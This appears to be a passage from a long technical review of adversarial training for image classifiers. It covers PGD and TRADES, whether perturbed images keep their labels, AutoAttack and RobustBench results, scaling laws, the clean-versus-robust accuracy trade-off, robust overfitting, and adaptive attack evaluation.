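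For example, suppose a model has two parameters, and perturbations A and B both give a loss of 1. Increasing the first parameter by 1 raises the loss at A by 3 and lowers the loss at B by 1. Increasing the second parameter by 1 raises both losses by 1. If PGD finds A, a gradient step with a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the first parameter by 0.03 and the second by 0.01. The loss at A drops to 0.90, but the loss at B rises to 1.02, so the worst-case loss goes up. Lowering only the second parameter by 0.01 would have reduced both losses to 0.99.

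The full theorem allows for ties. It gives the rate at which the maximum changes when θ moves in a direction h:

ρ′(θ; h) = max over all worst δ of h · ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ, y)

The corollary's proof takes h to be the gradient at one worst perturbation and wrongly infers that the robust loss must fall along −h because it rises along h. That would follow for a smooth function, but the maximum of several functions can rise in both directions, as it does at the bottom of a V. In the invented case, the loss rises at a rate of 10 along the gradient at A and at a rate of 2 in the opposite direction.

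Exact ties are probably rare in a real network, but the restart experiment found many separate peaks with almost the same loss, and a weight update of ordinary size could lower one and raise another. The random start may help, since the next attack on the same image can land on a different peak. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) applies the same criticism to text classifiers and describes a way to correct the problem by choosing among the worst-case examples based on the gradients they produce.

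In practice, PGD training steadily reduces the loss on adversarial examples, as Mądry and colleagues showed on both datasets. Latorre and colleagues proposed an update based on the full version of Danskin's theorem. However, they report that PGD training still performs better on networks that combine ReLU with batch normalisation (which rescales activations using the statistics of each batch), and that current theory can't explain why. The case for the standard loop therefore rests more on experiments than on the theorem.

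### TRADES uses the label once

The best-known variant changes what the model learns from the perturbed image. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced a method called TRADES, which minimises

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))

f(x) is the model's list of class probabilities for the clean image, and f(x′) is the list for a perturbed image within ε of it. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image with its label. The second measures how much the worst perturbation changes the prediction, without using the label. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses a KL divergence for the second term, which is zero when the two lists of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more.

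Suppose there are two classes and the weight 1/λ is 6. An attack lowers the probability the model assigns to the correct label for two images, one clear and one ambiguous.

| | Clear image | Ambiguous image |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right label, clean | 90% | 60% |
| Probability of the right label, perturbed | 60% | 55% |
| Loss in standard adversarial training | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| TRADES, first term | 0.11 | 0.51 |
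| TRADES, second term times 6 | 1.36 | 0.03 |

Standard adversarial training gives the ambiguous image the larger loss because it trains the model to answer confidently on every perturbed image. In TRADES, the second term of the loss penalises differences between the predictions on the clean and perturbed images. The ambiguous image adds almost nothing to this term because the attack barely changed the prediction. Only the first term, computed on the clean image, trains the model towards a confident answer.

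The inner attack in TRADES doesn't use the label either. It looks for the x′ whose prediction differs most from f(x). The gradient is zero at x, where the two predictions are equal, so the attack starts from x plus very small random noise. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues took ten PGD steps of size 0.007 with ε = 0.031 for pixel values scaled to 0–1, which is about 1.8 and 8 on the 0–255 scale.

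The loss is based on a theory that splits robust error into two parts. Natural error is the share of clean inputs that the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that the model gets right but that are within ε of its decision boundary, so some allowed perturbation changes the answer. The weight 1/λ controls how much boundary error counts. When Zhang and colleagues raised this weight from 0.1 to 5 on a small CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%.

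Zhang and colleagues show that natural error and robust error can conflict, using inputs spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1. They divide the line into stripes of width ε that alternate between two classes. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has no natural error, but its robust error is 100%, because an attacker can move any input into the next stripe. A classifier that always gives the same answer has 50% error on both measures. Moving an input into the next stripe also changes its true class, so robust error counts the first classifier's correct answer at the new position as a mistake.

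TRADES can also use unlabelled images, since its second term needs no label. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* combines TRADES with self-training, where a model trained in the ordinary way supplies the targets for unlabelled inputs. But TRADES still relies on the true class being the same throughout the perturbation set, because it trains the model to give one answer there, which is wrong wherever the true class changes.

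### How large can ε be before the label is wrong?

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who may change each pixel by 0.5 (ε = 0.5) can turn any image into a uniform grey square. Mądry and colleagues pointed this out about earlier work that had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, measured only with FGSM. Nobody can tell what a grey square used to show, so with ten equally common classes no classifier can have a worst-case accuracy above 10%. Adversarial training with an ε of 0.5 or more could train the model on the same grey square with all ten labels.

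Labels can become wrong at much smaller perturbations, because an attacker can turn one object into another without erasing it. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) defines invariance-based adversarial examples as inputs whose true class has changed although the model's answer has not, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for such inputs on MNIST. For each test digit, their program searched for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and then moved the original as far towards it as ε permitted. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people classified the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. An attack counted as successful if at least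 70% of the people agreed on a label different from the original.

| Largest change per pixel | How the digits were altered | Share that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | By program | 21% |
| 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | By program | 37% |
| 0.4 | By hand | 88% |

People labelled the unaltered digits almost unanimously. When the program could change a small number of pixels by any amount instead, it succeeded on 55% of digits, typically by changing about 25 of the 784 pixels.

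Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network at ε = 0.3, so at least about a fifth of digits can be turned into a different digit by a perturbation their training allowed. The share of training examples with wrong labels may be different, because the program searched for changes that would alter the human label, while the inner attack searches for changes that raise the model's loss.

Training did make the models ignore these changes, though. On the digits altered at ε = 0.3 that people had relabelled, an undefended network matched the human label 33% of the time, and a network trained with PGD at ε = 0.3 never did. Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network with a proven accuracy of at least 87% at ε = 0.4. On the 100 digits that the program had altered, it gave the original label for 96%, as the proof would suggest, but matched the human label for only 63%. On the 50 digits altered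 by hand, it matched the human label for 12%. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label, which was no longer right for many of the altered digits.

ε measures the size of a change in pixel values, not its effect on what the image shows. For a given image, let ε* be the size of the smallest change that alters its correct label. If ε is below ε*, the trained model may still fail on larger changes that leave the label correct. If ε is above ε*, training pushes the model towards wrong answers. ε* differs from image to image, so one ε for the whole dataset will be too small for some images and may be too large for others.

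A better measure of distance would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing a measure that always puts same-class images closer together than different-class images is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. With such a measure, one could classify any image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

A smaller ε reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In the same experiments, a network trained at ε = 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on digits altered by 0.3 or more. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training made the networks agree with people more often, but those trained with a large ε still did worse than an undefended network. According to *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), no method at that time could improve resistance to label-changing perturbations while keeping resistance to ordinary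 ones.

### Are the labels right at the usual setting for photographs?

The standard perturbation limit for CIFAR-10, 8/255, is about a tenth of the MNIST value, and for a long time the evidence that perturbations can change an image's correct label came from larger ones. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. They also cite an ImageNet example in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a printed shower curtain, although random noise of that size means nothing to a person.

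Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested directly whether images attacked at 8/255 keep their label. Under AutoAttack, their most robust network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions of these images, and the three people then classified the clean versions. Assuming the people would have classified the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set was 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that about 10% of adversarial test images no longer fit their label.

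The 10% is a rough estimate, and some of it has nothing to do with the attack, because the people would have misread some of these small, blurry pictures anyway. They did 25% worse on the attacked images than on the clean ones. Their average on the attacked images works out at about 64%, so they must have scored about 85% on the clean ones if the 25% is a proportion, or 89% if it is a difference in percentage points. There may also be errors in the other direction, since nobody checked the 7,371 images that the network got right.

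The study also counted invalid images more directly. It treated an image as valid if at least two of the four participants (three people and the network) gave the right label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had turned the original into a different recognisable object, such as a bird or deer. The rest no longer showed any clear object. Because only three people took part, all from the research team, the 7.3% figure could easily be off by a few percentage points.

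These were test images, and the training attack is weaker. Bartoldson and colleagues give one example from training, a picture of a horse that the ten-step PGD attack changed so that it could be a horse or a dog. They did not count how often this happens, but it probably becomes more common as the network becomes more robust. They cite Gaziv and colleagues, who found that adversarial images fool people more easily if the attacked network is already robust. Changes that look like faint noise to a person can fool an ordinary network, but a robust one has learned to ignore many of them, so the attacker has to change the picture in ways that people notice too.

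### Softer labels

A perturbation can also make an image less clear without turning it into something else. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) treats the true label of a perturbed image as a set of probabilities. If the true label is 90% horse and 10% something else, labelling the image "horse" with full certainty is slightly wrong. If every training image is like this, the effect is similar to mislabelling at least 10% of them.

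Dong and colleagues proved a lower bound on this label noise. For small perturbations, the bound grows in proportion to ε, and it is larger when the original images were ambiguous. The proof relies on assumptions about how smoothly the true label probabilities vary from image to image, and nobody can check those assumptions directly for photographs.

Evidence from training is indirect, but it is consistent with some adversarial examples having wrong labels. Adversarially trained networks often show robust overfitting, where robust accuracy on test images falls if training goes on too long. Wrong labels would help to explain this, since a network that keeps training eventually memorises them. Dong and colleagues found that robust overfitting gets worse as ε grows and as the training images get less clear. They also trained a network in the ordinary way on a fixed set of adversarial images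 made from 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, and it overfitted strongly at ε = 16/255. Networks trained on images with random noise did not, even at 80/255.

*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) gives a similar explanation. Robust overfitting did not occur when ε was small. Different networks also tended to have high losses on the same training images, which suggests the difficulty comes more from the images and their labels than from any one network. Neither study had people relabel the perturbed images, so the share of wrong labels remains unknown.

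As a remedy, Dong and colleagues propose replacing the copied label with the prediction of an adversarially trained model. They adjust the prediction's confidence, mix it with the original label, and automatically choose the settings that minimize the estimated noise. They report consistent improvements across several models and datasets. The disadvantage is that the label now partly depends on a model that makes mistakes.

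A simpler version is label smoothing, which takes a small part of the weight off the labelled class and spreads it evenly over all the classes. Bartoldson and colleagues used it with a setting of 0.1, together with TRADES, so they didn't train their network towards complete certainty in the copied label that each image started with.

### Text and malware

For text and programs, the developer can't rely on a small ε to keep the label correct. Changing one word in a film review can turn praise into criticism. Tramèr and colleagues mention a project by Kaushik and co-workers that asked people to change a document's meaning with as few edits as possible. The number of edits is a poor guide to whether the label still holds. A developer has to restrict the attack to edits that preserve the meaning, such as replacing a word with a close synonym, or have people check the results.

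With malware, the label depends on what the program does. A malicious file remains malicious if an edit leaves its harmful behaviour intact, however many bytes have changed, but changing a single byte can stop it from running. The developer can keep the label correct by allowing only edits that don't affect the program's behaviour, or by running the altered file to see whether it still does harm.

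## How much robustness does it give against standard attacks, and at what cost?

On the main photograph benchmarks, an ordinary network has a robust accuracy close to zero. The best adversarially trained networks reach 75% on CIFAR-10 and 62% on ImageNet, against perturbations of a fixed size and attacks not designed for these networks. Adversarial training also reduces accuracy on ordinary images somewhat and requires much more data and computing.

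### The first results

Mądry and colleagues used the PGD procedure from the previous section to train one network on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, then tested each against a series of stronger attacks.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | – |
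| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | – |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% | – |

The gain was very large. The same MNIST network, trained in the ordinary way, had 99.2% clean accuracy and 6.4% accuracy under FGSM.

Robust accuracy fell each time the attack got stronger. The researchers' CIFAR-10 network was 56% accurate against FGSM but only 46% accurate against PGD. None of the other PGD settings they tried lowered accuracy much further. A different loss function, taken from Carlini and Wagner's attacks, gave 46.8%.

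Attacks transferred from other networks did less damage, especially when the other network had ordinary training. The robust CIFAR-10 network had 86.0% accuracy on PGD examples made on an ordinarily trained copy, almost the same as its accuracy on clean images.

Network size also mattered. Mądry and colleagues began with a tiny MNIST network and repeatedly doubled it. The smallest networks could learn to read digits under ordinary training, but under PGD training they learned to give every digit the same label. For CIFAR-10, they made a standard network ten times wider. Their explanation is that a robust classifier has to keep a whole box of inputs around each training image on the right side of its decision boundary, which takes a more complicated boundary than separating the images alone.

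### AutoAttack and RobustBench

In the following years, each research group chose its own attack, step size and number of steps. This made results hard to compare, and a poor choice of attack made a defence look better than it was. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack to remove those choices. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds:

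1. **APGD-CE** is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at fixed points during 100 steps. If fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far.
2. **Targeted APGD-DLR** works the same way with a different loss, and steers the image towards each of nine wrong classes in turn.
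3. **Targeted FAB** minimises the size of the perturbation that changes the answer, instead of maximising the loss within ε.
4. **Square Attack** tries random changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries. It needs only the model's outputs, so misleading gradients don't affect it.

The second loss is there because cross-entropy can fail when a network is extremely confident. If a network gives three classes the scores 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct, cross-entropy turns the scores into probabilities and the correct class gets 87%. Multiplying all the network's scores by 100 doesn't change its decision on any image, but it makes the probabilities of the wrong classes so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to zero. The gradient is then exactly zero, so PGD has no direction to follow.

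The DLR loss (difference of logits ratio) divides one gap between scores by another:

DLR = −(correct score − best wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

For the scores 5, 3 and 1, the DLR loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. It is also −0.5 for 500, 300 and 100, so scaling up the scores no longer makes the gradient vanish. In Croce and Hein's tests, one CIFAR-10 network had 79.67% accuracy under APGD-CE and 41.16% under targeted APGD-DLR.

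Each of the other attacks also failed badly on at least one network. For one CIFAR-10 defence with 79.28% clean accuracy, FAB found no adversarial examples, but Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.44% and the four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 defended networks that had no random component. For all but one, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. The robust accuracy of one CIFAR-10 defence fell from a published 31.4% to zero.

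Networks trained with PGD held up much better. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, less than two percentage points below their own 20-step PGD result, and their MNIST network had 88.50%. This is good evidence that PGD training gives real robustness and that the earlier results weren't a product of badly tuned attacks. Croce and Hein also found that the most robust defences they tested were all variations on adversarial training.

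AutoAttack needs no tuning and lowered almost every published robustness figure, so it suited RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers that covered more than 120 defences by 2022. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), RobustBench lists each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the lowest accuracy found with any attack. The second figure is useful because AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks and can overstate the robustness of a defence that happens to resist them all. RobustBench excludes some types of defence for the same reason, and invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks.

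A leaderboard at one ε also hides differences between networks. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) measured robust accuracy over a range of ε. When ε changed, all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two places in the ranking, and 17 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five under an ℓ₂ limit. Over the whole range of ε, the paper's own sets of attacks matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of 13 networks under an ℓ∞ limit. Small differences on RobustBench therefore mean little, although a rise of 30 points does not depend on these details.

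### How the best results improved

These CIFAR-10 networks mark the main steps since 2017. All the robust accuracies are against AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, except for TRADES, which uses the nearly identical ε = 0.031.

| Year | What was new | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Additional training images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
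| 2023 | 50 million generated images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2023 | The same, with a redesigned network | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | More generated images and computing, larger network | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2024 | Adjustment after training | 93.6% | 75.28% |

The largest gains came from more training data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers trained generative models to produce new pictures of the same ten classes. Carlini's *Initial Query* reproduces the leaderboard, in which the two leading networks of 2023 each used 50 million generated images.

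Bartoldson and colleagues set the 73.71% record with 300 million different generated images, mixing in one real image for every seven generated ones. A network they trained on generated images alone reached 71.7%, still higher than the 2023 leaders.

The 75.28% record comes from MeanSparse, a method that alters a network's internal features after training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that it was still the best result on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 table in July 2026. The newest network on the whole leaderboard dated from 2024. Progress may have slowed, or researchers may have stopped submitting to RobustBench.

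On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, the one network that Croce and Hein tested had 63.4% clean and 27.6% robust accuracy. The best entry in Bunzel's 2026 study, a large vision transformer with MeanSparse, had 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy. Generated data can't explain much of this gain, since 29 of the 30 ImageNet networks used no extra training data. Larger, better-designed networks and improved training recipes probably account for most of it.

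### Scaling laws and the ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know how far more data and computing could take this. They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million generated images. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss under attack from the size of the run:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the researchers estimated the other values from their runs. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grow. E is the loss that remains however large both become.

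B and E also depend on the quality of the generated images, measured by FID, which is 0 when the images have the same statistics as real ones. With one of the best generators (FID 1.76), E was 0.56. The formula predicts 0.48 for perfect images.

The formula implies that the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate, so a developer with four times as much computing should roughly double both. A network half the recommended size can reach the same loss with about 10% more computing if it is trained on more images. By this standard, the previous record network, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its dataset. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of training computation on a network with 79 million parameters, and robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%.

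The formula also predicts that robust accuracy can't exceed about 90%, even with perfect images and unlimited computing. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest AI chips available in 2024. That is nearly a billion times the number used for their record network, which took a little over 10²¹.

That is an extrapolation over about nine orders of magnitude, and I would not rely much on the exact numbers. A second fitted formula gave a somewhat different remaining loss of 0.52. All the runs used one family of networks and one training recipe on one dataset, and a better design would follow a different curve. The more reliable conclusion is that scaling up the 2024 method will bring only small gains.

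The ceiling is close to the 90.46% that people scored on the attacked images. The previous section traced this limit to images that no longer fit their labels. Those images explain only part of the gap between the network and people. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed those 727 images, the network scored 79.49% and people scored 96.46%.

### The cost in clean accuracy

The wide CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues used classified 95.2% of clean images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training, so its error rate rose from 4.8% to 12.7%. An operator has to accept this higher error rate on clean images even if the system is rarely attacked.

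Papers on robust networks often leave out the ordinary network's accuracy, so Bunzel compared 186 networks on RobustBench with ordinary ones. The fairest comparison uses only cases where someone had published the ordinary accuracy of exactly the same architecture:

| Benchmark | Networks compared | Average change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂, ε = 0.5 | 9 | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 41 | −7.9 points |
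| ImageNet, ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | 30 | −8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 10 | −14.0 points |

CIFAR-100 has the same kind of pictures as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, and robust networks lose the most accuracy there. In all the matched comparisons, some of which used similar rather than identical architectures, no robust network beat its ordinary counterpart by more than 0.4 points.

The matched figures probably understate how much clean accuracy robust networks lose. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 networks were trained on extra data, which most of the ordinary networks lacked, and Bunzel used ImageNet accuracies from ordinary networks trained with an older recipe. The best ordinary networks of any design reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91% on ImageNet, and the most robust networks score 5.9 and 12.2 points lower.

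The loss of clean accuracy has shrunk over time. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet networks rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those from 2024. On CIFAR-10, the record networks gained more than six points of clean accuracy between 2017 and 2024, while their robust accuracy rose by 31 points. A developer with a fixed network and dataset still has to choose between clean and robust accuracy, as Zhang and colleagues showed by changing the weight in TRADES, but more data and larger networks improve both.

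### Is the trade-off inherent?

In 2019 Tsipras and colleagues argued that even a perfect training method would face the trade-off. They used an artificial task with two kinds of evidence. In one version, the first input number is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Another 10,000 numbers are each almost pure noise, with a standard deviation of 1 and an average only 0.03 from zero in the direction of the label.

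A classifier that averages the 10,000 weak numbers is right 99.9% of the time, and one that uses only the first number is right 95% of the time. An attacker who can shift every number by up to 0.06 can make the weak numbers lean toward the wrong class by 0.03, which cuts the averaging classifier's accuracy to 0.1%. The classifier that uses only the first number is still right 95% of the time, because a shift of 0.06 can't turn +1 into −1.

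No classifier can avoid this problem. After the attack, a typical input labelled +1 has a first number of +1 and weak numbers that lean towards −1. A clean input labelled −1 looks the same in the 5% of cases where its first number is wrong. The classifier must treat both alike, so it gets either the rare clean inputs or the common attacked inputs wrong. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues implies that a classifier with 99% clean accuracy on this task has at most 19% robust accuracy.

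This applies to photographs only if they contain a lot of useful evidence that an attacker can easily reverse. Zhang and colleagues' alternating-stripes example shows a similar conflict, but in that example the attacker also changes the true class.

People are a weaker counterexample than they seem, even though they recognise both clean and attacked pictures well. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that the attacks in their study targeted the network, so people's score of 90.46% does not measure how well they would do against attacks designed to fool people.

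Raghunathan and colleagues, in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, showed that the trade-off can appear even when a perfect and fully robust model exists. They attribute this to too little data. For example, suppose the right answer is always the sum of the second and third input numbers, so the true weights are (0, 1, 1), and the only training example is the input (0, 0, 1) with the answer 1. Many weights fit this example, and training picks the smallest, (0, 0, 1).

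Adding the perturbed input (1, 1, 0), whose correct answer is also 1, changes the smallest weights that fit both inputs to (0.5, 0.5, 1). The model fits the correct label exactly, but it now relies on the first number, which has nothing to do with the answer. If the first number has a variance of 10 in ordinary inputs and the second has a variance of 1, the average squared error on clean data rises from 1 to 2.75. More data would fix this, and even unlabelled inputs help, because they can be used to estimate how much the first number varies.

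If Tsipras and colleagues are right about photographs, part of the gap will remain however much data a developer uses, but if the problem is mainly a lack of data, the gap should keep shrinking as data is added. The record networks trained on generated images fit the lack-of-data explanation fairly well, but they were also larger, and their clean accuracy is still below that of the best ordinary networks.

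Two papers from 2026 try to reduce the loss of clean accuracy by changing the training method. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied boundary samples, which are training images that the network classifies correctly but that an attack a tenth of the usual size can make it misclassify. In a test with a small network on CIFAR-10, changing the size of the perturbations on these images had almost no effect on robustness, and the right size improved clean accuracy. Reducing the perturbations on the other training images lowered robustness a lot.

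This suggests that some of the clean accuracy lost in standard adversarial training brings no gain in robustness. Wang and colleagues used the finding to design a method that applies smaller perturbations to boundary samples and adds a term to the loss. They report a better balance between clean accuracy and robustness than four standard methods and 14 more recent ones.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, studied methods that also train on images altered to make the network more confident. They found that the extra confidence often came from the background instead of the object. Removing all backgrounds also hurt performance, since some classes are easier to recognise in their usual setting. Their method adjusts the background's influence for each image, and they report higher clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100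 and ImageNet.

Both groups compared their methods with other forms of adversarial training. Improving on those shows that the trade-off was worse than it had to be. Showing that the trade-off has disappeared would require a robust network that matches an ordinary one with the same architecture and data, and Bunzel's comparisons contain almost no case of this.

### Why robust training needs more data

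Schmidt and colleagues showed in 2018 that learning a robust classifier can take more examples than learning an accurate one. In the model behind the proof, as Wang and colleagues describe it, each example is a fixed set of values, one per input position, multiplied by the label (+1 or −1), plus random noise. One labelled example can be enough for high clean accuracy in this setting, but robust accuracy takes many more.

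Suppose there are 10,000 positions, the fixed values are all +1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A simple classifier multiplies one training example by its label and uses the result as its weights. On a new input, the margin averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,500, so the classifier is almost always right. The errors in the weights are as likely to help as to hurt, so over 10,000 positions they mostly cancel out.

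These errors do not cancel out under attack. An attacker who can change each input by ε reduces the margin by ε‖w‖₁ (see the section on regularisation), and ‖w‖₁, the sum of absolute weights, includes every error in full. The weights here have an average size of about 4.1, so with ε = 0.5 the attacker removes about 20,000, twice the margin, and robust accuracy is close to zero. Averaging ten examples instead of using one reduces the noise in the weights, and their average size falls to about 1.5. The attacker then removes only about 7,500, and robust accuracy is above 99%.

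The gap between the two requirements grows roughly as √d/log d, where d is the number of input values. That ratio is about 7 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and about 33 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. These figures leave out constant factors and apply only to the artificial model, so a developer can't use them to decide how many photographs to collect. But they are consistent with the results on CIFAR-10, where extra images produced the largest gains. Wang and colleagues also prove that unlabelled examples can close the gap in the same model, and that the number needed grows as √d.

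### Robust overfitting

Too little data also worsens robust overfitting, the late fall in robust test accuracy that the previous section linked to wrong labels. In 2020 Rice and colleagues found that the fall usually begins soon after the first cut in the learning rate, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Ordinary training can usually continue long after the network fits its training images without much loss of test accuracy.

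The simplest remedy is to stop training at the peak, which the developer finds by attacking a set of images held back from training. In Croce and Hein's tests, the CIFAR-10 network that Rice and colleagues trained this way scored 53.42%, against 53.08% for TRADES and 44.04% for the original PGD-trained network. The networks differ in design, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that stopping earlier would have achieved much of the apparent progress between 2017 and 2020.

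Developers can also prevent overfitting by training on more images. For their scaling-law runs, Bartoldson and colleagues generated enough data to use almost every image only once, so the networks had little chance to memorise any. But networks trained on poorer generated images began to overfit sooner.

### Computing and other costs

Each step of the inner attack needs a gradient calculation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Larger networks and datasets multiply this further. Their record network took more than 10²¹ operations to learn to sort pictures 32 pixels wide into ten classes. They estimate that training the language model Llama 7B on a trillion words and word fragments took about 4 × 10²² operations, at most forty times as many.

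To reduce computation, Shafahi and colleagues (2019) reused gradient calculations between the attack and the weight update, and Wong and colleagues (2020) went back to a single attack step with a random start. Their CIFAR-10 networks had accuracies of 41.47% and 43.21% under AutoAttack, a little below the original PGD-trained network. These methods avoid most of the computation for the inner attack, but they don't reduce the resources needed for the extra data or the larger network.

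Training data may also be easier to recover from robust networks. In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) studied attacks that use a face-recognition network's parameters to reconstruct the faces in its training set. Several existing privacy defences made the networks easier to fool with adversarial examples, almost exactly in proportion to the privacy they gained. Each percentage-point drop in reconstruction success came with a loss of 0.31 to 5.4 points of robust accuracy, depending on the size of the perturbation.

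The researchers then reversed adversarial training, teaching a network to depend on fragile patterns, and successful reconstructions fell from 84% to 6.5%. They suggest that robust networks may therefore be worse for privacy in general. The patterns that survive an attack tend to be visible to people, such as the shape of a face, and an attacker needs those same patterns to reconstruct the face. But the experiments mostly made networks less robust than usual, so it is still uncertain how much extra information an adversarially trained network reveals.

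## How is a defence tested against an attacker who adapts to it?

Almost all the robust accuracies in the previous section come from attacks that existed before the network did. An attacker who studies the finished network may find a better one, so a fair test must include an attempt to find it. Two groups of researchers tested 22 published defences this way in 2018 and 2020. Only two kept the accuracy their developers had claimed, and both were forms of adversarial training.

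### Why moving second helps

The defender fixes the weights first, and the attacker then chooses a perturbation with those weights in view. Suppose network 1 misclassifies an image only under perturbation A, and network 2 misclassifies it only under perturbation B. If the attacker had to commit first, the defender could always pick the network that survives. Because the defender commits first, the attacker always wins, using A against network 1 and B against network 2. For any loss,

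min over θ of max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ≥ max over δ of min over θ of L(θ, x + δ, y)

Defending a model is easier when the attacker moves first, because the defender can respond to a known attack. A developer who adjusts a defence until the published attacks fail has this advantage. Once the model is in use, the developer has moved first, and attackers can adapt to the defence.

The defender also has far more to get right than the attacker, who needs only one allowed version of an image to be misclassified. In a CIFAR-10 image at ε = 8/255, each of the 3,072 pixel values can take up to 17 whole-number levels, so the defender must correctly classify up to 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, allowed versions. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that the same imbalance applies to evidence. One working attack shows that a defence fails,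 but its developer has to show that no attack can work.

### What the attacker may know

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that uses knowledge of the finished defence and is restricted only by the threat model, the developer's statement of what the attacker may know and do. A developer might try to keep the architecture, the weights, the training algorithm or the training data secret. Athalye and colleagues argue that any convincing threat model should at least give the attacker the architecture, the training algorithm and the chance to submit inputs. The defences they tested all claimed white-box robustness, so they used the weights too. If a defence makes random choices, the attacker knows how it makes them but not how they will turn out.

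The developer also can't assume that the attacker has little computing power. If an attack takes ten seconds on one network and one second on another, and succeeds equally often on both, the first network is no more robust than the second.

An adaptive test loses its value if the developer later changes the defence, because the attack was designed for the old version. Athalye and colleagues therefore compare the final adaptive attack to the final check on test data, which should come after all adjustments.

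### Scoring by the worst attack on each input

Testers usually run several attacks, and the accuracy they report depends on how they combine the results. Suppose attack A fools a network on images 1–4 out of ten, and attack B fools it on images 4–7. Each attack alone leaves 60% accuracy, so reporting the lower of the two figures gives 60%. But a real attacker can try both attacks on each image, and the network withstands both only on images 8, 9 and 10, so its accuracy is 30%.

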